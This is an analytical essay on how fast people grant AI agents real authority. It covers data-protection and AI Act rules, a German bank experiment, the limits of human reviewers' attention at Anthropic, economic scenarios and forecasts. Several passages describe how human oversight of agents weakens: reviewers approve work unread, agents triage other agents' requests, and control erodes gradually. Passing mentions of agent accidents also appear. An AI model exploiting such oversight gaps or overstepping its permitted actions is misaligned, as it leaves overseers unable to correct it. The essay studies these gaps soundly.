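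Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is an automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often lets the applicant appeal after the decision instead of requiring an employee to approve it beforehand.

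A bank could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "agree" on every refusal. Guidance from European data protection authorities partly closes this loophole by requiring meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority over the decision as well as who had formal authority.

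Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as by matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

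Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Unless that postponement has become law, Article 14 already applies to a bank's credit-scoring system.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgment, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use AI to gather records and suggest an answer, but the law makes no exception for more accurate software.

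Rules like these preserve some of the gap between accepting AI advice and letting AI act, however much users trust it. Even if every patient in California trusted an insurer's software completely, the insurer would still have to pay a professional to decide.

### A banker with the final say

Companies can also have a commercial reason to keep a person involved. Yang and colleagues tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained an AI on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

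In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. They decided the final recommendations and earned more if these were right. Their recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the choices of 130. For each of ten loans, customers decided whether to invest €100 or keep it, once without advice and once with it. Each customer had at least a 10% chance of receiving the real outcome of one decision. One group learned that its advice came from an AI, and a second group learned that its advice came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

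For four of the loans, the AI and the banker working with it gave identical advice. Customers followed it in 79.2% of decisions when a banker had the final say and in 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. This comparison treats four decisions by one customer as if four people had made them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The effect was still statistically significant when Yang and colleagues analysed all ten loans and allowed for repeated decisions by the same customer.

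Customers followed the joint advice from the banker and the AI about as much as the advice they thought came from a banker alone. If they had expected the two to correct each other's mistakes, they should have followed the joint advice more. The banker's involvement also mattered more for riskier loans. In another experiment, conducted online, Yang and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from emotional trust in the source. They found no evidence that people thought the advice was more accurate.

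Customers in every group made the final decision themselves, so the experiment measures how closely they followed advice, not whether they would let anyone invest for them. It shows that a person's authority over an AI can make its advice more persuasive even when that person doesn't make it more accurate. Following the recommendations more closely raised customers' returns because the recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been worse, the same trust in the banker would have lost them money.

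### When the human check fails

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and made two objections. The first is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The second is that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, while the blame for errors can fall on the employees who were supposed to catch them.

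Recent evidence supports the first objection, even for experts. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two options had been equally attractive and the agent had had no influence. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But companies keep experts in charge of these choices because they want them to be based on the expert's experience and values, and in this study they often followed the agent's randomly assigned preference instead.

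Reviewers also run out of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees instead build monitoring tools and oversee the agents' work as a whole. That may be a better use of their attention, but it leaves much of the output unread. Many programmers likewise approve an agent's actions without close review.

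The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors when they have information the algorithm lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm shows them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence.

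This reply doesn't justify every requirement for a human signature. A bank employee who sees only a credit score and an "agree" button has no independent information, so they are unlikely to catch a wrong score. California's law is better than a bare approval requirement because the professional has to consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers would still have to give the professional enough time to do so.

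Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence. A company could gather similar evidence by adding known errors to its reviewers' queue. If they caught 40 out of 50, the reviewers' true catch rate would probably be between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. If they caught only 5, the company would know that its agent was already making most of the decisions.

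A person can still be useful in a role that prevents few errors. A rejected loan applicant may want to explain a missed payment to an employee who can change the result, and the bank needs someone to answer for any unlawful treatment. An appeal can serve both purposes without anyone approving every application first. The bank must then ensure that applicants know they can appeal and that the employee who hears them has the time and authority to reverse the decision.

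## What the gap implies for the pace of AI autonomy

Employers, insurers and lawmakers can restrict an AI agent long after its users have stopped worrying about it, so the gap closes much faster in some kinds of work than in others. A dash in the table means there is no clear date.

| Task | Automated advice became common | Authority first granted | How widely granted | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
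| Avoiding mid-air collisions | By the end of 1993 (US requirement) | August 2009 | 31% of A320-family aircraft in 2021 | Regulators, Airbus, airlines |
| Diabetic eye screening | – | April 2018 | About 15,000 US insurance claims by mid-2023 | The FDA, clinics, insurers |
| Taxi driving | – | 2020, in Phoenix | Over 500,000 Waymo rides a week | State regulators, passengers |
| Editing code | Early 2020s | 2025 | From about 20% (new users) to over 40% (experienced users) of Claude Code sessions | The programmer, sometimes an employer |
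| Shopping | By 2026 | September 2025, in Google's payment protocol | 9% of consumers would allow it | Shoppers, merchants, banks |
| Renewing prescriptions | – | January 2026, in Utah | Physicians still reviewed every order in July | The state, the company |

About 16 years passed between the American deadline for collision advice on airliners and an autopilot that could act on that advice. Programmers went from tools that suggested lines of code to agents that ran commands in about three years, and about a year later the heaviest users were auto-approving over 40% of their sessions. Utah's renewal agent formally received its authority in January 2026 but still had none in practice six months later.

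The rows count different things, including aircraft, insurance claims, coding sessions and stated intentions, so an average delay would mean very little. An average of ten years, for example, would be far too long for coding and too short for aviation.

### Why counting users misleads

Suppose 10% of an AI product's users let it act without approval, and each of them causes 50 times as many actions as each of the other users. For every 100 users,

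share of actions delegated = (10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 90 × 1) = 500 / 590 = 85%

If 10% of users let an agent act without approval, and each generates 50 times as many actions as a user who doesn't, that small group would account for most agent activity, as heavy users do with driverless taxis. A survey would still find that 90% of users refuse to delegate. The difference could be that large because an agent on auto-approve can work through the night, while one that needs permission stops when its user goes to a meeting. Even if delegating users generated only 9 times as many actions each, they would still account for half of the total.

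Counting actions can mislead in the other direction. If each delegated action involves $1 and every other action involves $100, the delegating users' agents handle $500 and everybody else's handle $9,000. Then 85% of the actions happen without approval, but they involve only about 5% of the money.

In Anthropic's records of its public API, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents jobs with many steps in a row, such as repeated file edits. An agent that made one important decision a day would barely appear in it. The estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is therefore a poor measure of how often people keep control of consequential decisions.

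Claude also rated groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy, both from 1 to 10. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups combined high autonomy with high risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone carried out the trades, so some of these actions may have been simulations.

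### How many actions one person can approve

An agent that needs permission can work only as fast as someone can give it. Let T be the minutes a person has for reviews each day, t the minutes each review takes, and r the share of actions that need approval. Then

maximum actions per day = T / (t × r)

A person who spends 120 minutes a day reviewing AI actions, at two minutes each, can approve 60. If only one action in ten needs approval, the AI can take up to 600 actions a day.

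| Share of actions needing approval | Two minutes per review | 30 seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 240 |
| One in 10 | 600 | 2,400 |
| One in 100 | 6,000 | 24,000 |

A faster model doesn't raise these limits. If an agent could take 6,000 actions a day but needed two minutes of review for each, it would spend 99% of its time waiting. To raise the limits, the user can add reviewers, exempt more actions from review or spend less time on each review. Shorter reviews are tempting because they don't require changing a rule, but a person who cuts them from two minutes to 12 seconds has probably raised the limit tenfold by reading less.

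Exempting nine in ten actions from review also depends on choosing the right ones. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, and the software that selects actions for review catches 90% of those. Out of 600 actions a day, six will be dangerous, and on average 0.6 of those will go ahead without review, or three in a five-day week, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### When agents work more hours than people

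Anthropic's own staff have already run into this limit. Wilmers and colleagues used usage records, calendars, surveys and interviews to study them, and found that agents' total working hours overtook employees' in March 2026. By August, interactive agents alone had reached the six-to-one ratio mentioned earlier. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the August figure leaves out fully autonomous agents, so the ratio for all agents was higher.

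An employee who did nothing but supervise six agents would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work, enough for five two-minute reviews. If the agent took 200 actions in that hour, the employee could approve one in 40.

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department. The last column shows how much someone could read in ten hours a week, the same 120 minutes a day as before.

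| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers couldn't have read everything the agents wrote, even without sleeping. They may not have needed to, since agents write many intermediate notes and an engineer can often judge a program by running its tests. But at this volume, the engineers couldn't have closely reviewed every step.

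*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. At best, then, full authority would let agents finish the same work in a fifth of the time. The real gain would be much smaller, because a session also waits while an employee has lunch or decides what to ask for next, and even an agent with full authority needs to know what its user wants. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

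Employees responded by devoting a larger share of their interactive sessions to managing agents, up from 10% to 22%. Some employees set up agents to sort requests from other agents, or had one agent check another's work. One engineer complained that agents present trivial requests as urgently as serious ones, so good sorting could save a lot of attention. However, an agent that decides which requests a person sees also gains some authority over what that person can stop.

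Despite the shortage of attention, engineers' code commits (the sets of changes they save to a project) increased fivefold in six months. Anthropic got past the formula's limit by letting most actions proceed without individual approval.

Other companies may take much longer to do the same. Anthropic's employees know Claude unusually well, their company sells it, and one of them described "eternal pressure" to work fast and use it for everything. The study is therefore better evidence of what a willing company can do than of how typical companies will behave.

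### The economic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030, without saying how likely each one is. Its model calculates the share of work done with AI by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by how often people use it for those tasks. A separate number gives the share of that work AI does without a worker.

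| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does outright | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| All work AI does outright | – | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Increase in GDP compared with no AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

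If AI had the abilities of the extreme scenario but people used it only as often as in the modest one, it would be involved in 10% of work instead of 30%. That 20-point gap would resemble Anthropic's "deployment overhang", in which capable systems go unused. Korinek similarly says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI will have no economic effect if nobody uses it.

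The share of work that AI does outright is only a rough guide to its authority, since a lawyer can still decide whether to sign a contract that AI wrote. Korinek and colleagues chose 50% for the modest scenario because about half of the usage of Claude's chat product looks like automation. In later usage data, Anthropic found that just over half of conversations in that product involved helping or teaching the user instead.

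Korinek and colleagues also keep the automated share constant within each scenario, but people may delegate more as they gain experience, as the coding records suggest. If companies raised that share from 50% to 90% by 2030, the modest scenario would end with AI doing 3.6% of all work outright instead of 2%. The total would still be small because adoption is slow.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to offer the first signs of which of these three paths is unfolding. All three start with people using AI on 10% of the occasions when it could help, and each follows an S-shaped curve to its value for 2030. The share would be 12%, 16% or 19% in mid-2027 and 15%, 24% or 33% in mid-2028.

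The starting share is uncertain, though. Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose 10% because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. An error of a few percentage points could hide the difference between the scenarios in 2027, but probably not in 2028.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10% had expectations in line with the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data showed.

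### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect adoption to be slow even if AI improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

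Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), separates four stages: developers improve a model, they turn it into products, users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws change. Better models don't remove the obstacles in the last two stages. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most doctors to keep making their own decisions because of malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. They cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Even advice was spreading slowly at that time, though models have improved a lot since.

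The original essay also predicts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. The growth of agent management at Anthropic supports this, although the output the engineers leave unread suggests that such control can be quite loose.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025. That still seems plausible for patients and shoppers, but it already looks wrong for programmers. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, more than doubled after late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

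Evidence from one profession can't refute a prediction about the whole world, and the theory is hard to refute in any case. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as a framework for how technology affects society, and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. In July, Narayanan (2026) repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds until such a discontinuity occurs. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

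In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that full automation is only one direction AI could take. Developers could put more effort into tools that help teams of people and AI models work together. How much authority people hand over would then depend partly on which products companies choose to build, as well as on how willing people are to delegate.

### Forecasts of rapid change

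In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, far fewer people decide whether to delegate. An AI company uses its own agents to speed up AI research and hands them more and more of the work. Patients and shoppers could refuse to let AI act for them without slowing this down, because only the company's managers have to agree.

In the scenario, the AI assistants of mid-2025 ask users to confirm purchases and struggle to attract wide use, which is close to what happened with shopping in chatbots. The Anthropic staff study also supports the scenario's assumption that AI companies delegate to AI sooner than their customers do. The study doesn't support the later stage, in which most human researchers have little left to contribute, because Anthropic's hiring managers were placing more emphasis on applicants' judgment and autonomy.

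Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, made forecasts for 2026 in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the social effects wrong, as he has conceded. That record is a reason to take the scenario's account of capabilities more seriously than its account of how society responds.

Other forecasts of rapid adoption have met the same objection. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes the reaction to Plan A, a scenario that includes 50% growth in 2032. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubted both the growth and the speed at which AI would spread.

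The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical forecasts from a panel of several hundred experts. In its first results, from late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. That forecast includes any kind of help, so we can't infer from it who makes the decisions. The panel's taxi forecast is more useful because a driverless car has authority to act. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024.

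Waymo now provides rides at more than five times its average 2024 rate, so the share is probably around 1%. To reach 20% by the end of 2030, the share would have to more than double every year. Waymo grew faster than that in 2025, but its weekly rides rose by only about a quarter between February and November 2026, not counting freeway trips. Unless new cities or rival companies speed up growth considerably, the forecast looks too high.

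### What could shorten the delay

Competition gives companies a reason to drop approvals, especially when others bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose two retailers use the same agent to handle refunds, and only one pays 50 cents to review each decision. With the earlier figures of 98% reliability and $200 per mistake, each review prevents an average loss of $3.20. But if customers bear 90% of the losses because few of them complain, each review saves the retailer only 32 cents. The retailer that reviews every refund will have higher costs than its rival, even though its customers are better off.

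Changing defaults can work even faster, because users don't have to make a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. When OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, use of these models increased dramatically. If a popular assistant switched from asking permission to acting unless told otherwise, much of the gap could disappear without anyone trusting AI more. But its maker would have to expect more complaints about mistakes, which may be why coding agents such as Claude Code still ask by default.

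Younger firms can also delegate without first removing an approval process. Anthropic found in interviews with companies that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A new company can start out organised that way. If older firms lost 5% of their business each year to new firms that let agents act alone, the new firms would have 23% of the market after five years (1 − 0.95⁵), even if no older firm changed its rules.

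The same reorganisation may leave fewer people able to review an agent's work. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Expert reviews would then become scarcer and more expensive. Companies might respond by using agents more cautiously, but they could just as easily skip the reviews.

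### What could lengthen it

After accidents, regulators and companies have mostly narrowed AI systems' authority instead of ending it. California barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, and Replit separated its users' live databases from their test versions. An accident that killed several bystanders would probably cause a longer delay, because regulators would be acting for people who had never agreed to the risk.

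Liability works against competition by making companies pay for mistakes they could otherwise leave to their customers. If the retailer had to cover the full $200 for each mistake, it would keep reviewing refunds until the agent's error rate fell to one in 320, the break-even point given earlier. Liability therefore delays delegation less as agents become more reliable.

A law that reserves a decision for a person, such as California's rule for health insurers, causes a delay that better software can't shorten. Legislators would have to change the law, and they have little reason to hurry if most voters are comfortable with it.

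The pressure to delegate is probably strongest in office work, where a manager can change the rules and no law requires a human decision. In medicine, credit and transport, a company that wants to delegate sooner usually needs permission from someone who benefits little from the money it would save.

### Can people lose control without giving it up?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could erode human control even if no AI tries to seize power and nobody wants humans to lose control. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in their decisions lose business to companies that don't, and governments come to depend less on taxes from wages. People then have less money and influence to demand their role back, even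 though each step made sense to whoever took it.

Workers now receive about 60% of national income. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, that share falls by 2030 to 59.4% in the modest scenario, 56.1% in the substantial one and 45.2% in the extreme one. Workers would still have considerable economic power in the first two. In the extreme scenario, most income would go to the owners of capital, and a government could start to depend more on them than on workers.

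Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption suggests that governments, companies and individuals have many chances to intervene, because AI has its effects when people deploy it. A law that binds every company in a market also removes the competitive disadvantage of keeping a person involved. In California, for example, no insurer can undercut the others by leaving out the health professional. Customers can also reward human control. At the German savings bank, they followed advice more often when a banker had the final say.

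This reply is fairly convincing for services that one government can regulate. It is weaker for work that companies can move abroad and for decisions that no law protects. At Anthropic, agents came to produce far more than engineers could read, which could have happened without anyone deciding that engineers should give up control. A legal requirement for human review can also have little effect if reviewers have too little time to disagree. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still applies if people keep their formal rights but lose the practical ability to use them.

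### Estimates by type of task

The estimates below are rough judgments for the US at the end of 2030. They assume that AI keeps improving without a sudden leap from self-improvement, that no accident leads to a broad ban, and that courts continue to hold companies responsible for their agents.

| Type of task | Estimate for the end of 2030 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Code edits and other digital work that people can test and undo | 80–95% of agents' actions happen without prior approval | Agents work on copies that people can restore |
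| Low-risk changes to companies' live systems | 60–80% of organisations allow some | Failures become rarer after testing |
| Small, repeated purchases | 20–40% of online shoppers let an agent make some | Refunds, spending limits and merchants' cooperation |
| Driverless taxi rides | 3–15% of ride-hailing trips | States keep licensing them |
| Routine prescription renewals | Under 5% nationally | Other states follow Utah, and trials find few missed dangers |
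| Decisions the law reserves for a person | Close to 0% | Legislators keep the laws |

The coding estimate follows from the limit on programmers' attention. If programmers now approve half of their agents' actions and keep spending the same time on reviews, they can approve only 17% when the agents take three times as many actions, and 5% when they take ten times as many. The estimate would be too high if companies used cheaper models to prepare short, reliable summaries that let people approve many actions at once.

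In VentureBeat's August survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations already allowed some changes to live systems without review or were building towards it. For 60% of organisations to allow this, those plans would have to succeed and most organisations without autonomous agents would have to adopt them. Reaching 80% would also require about half of the organisations that now rule out unreviewed changes to allow them. The 47% could be too high because the respondents selected themselves.

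The low end of the range for shopping is about twice the 9% of people who would now let an agent buy on its own. The range is based on the finding that many more people accept an automatic purchase if they can cancel it or set a limit. If merchants and banks don't agree on who pays for mistakes, the actual share could stay near 9%.

If driverless taxis now made up 1% of ride-hailing trips, their share would reach about 3% in four years if it grew by a third each year, and about 16% if it doubled each year. A serious accident could keep it well below 3%. AI seems likely to handle fewer than 5% of prescription renewals on its own because Utah is a small state, but that could change if one large state allowed it too.

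The estimate for reserved decisions covers only formal authority, since a hurried reviewer may approve nearly everything the software proposes.
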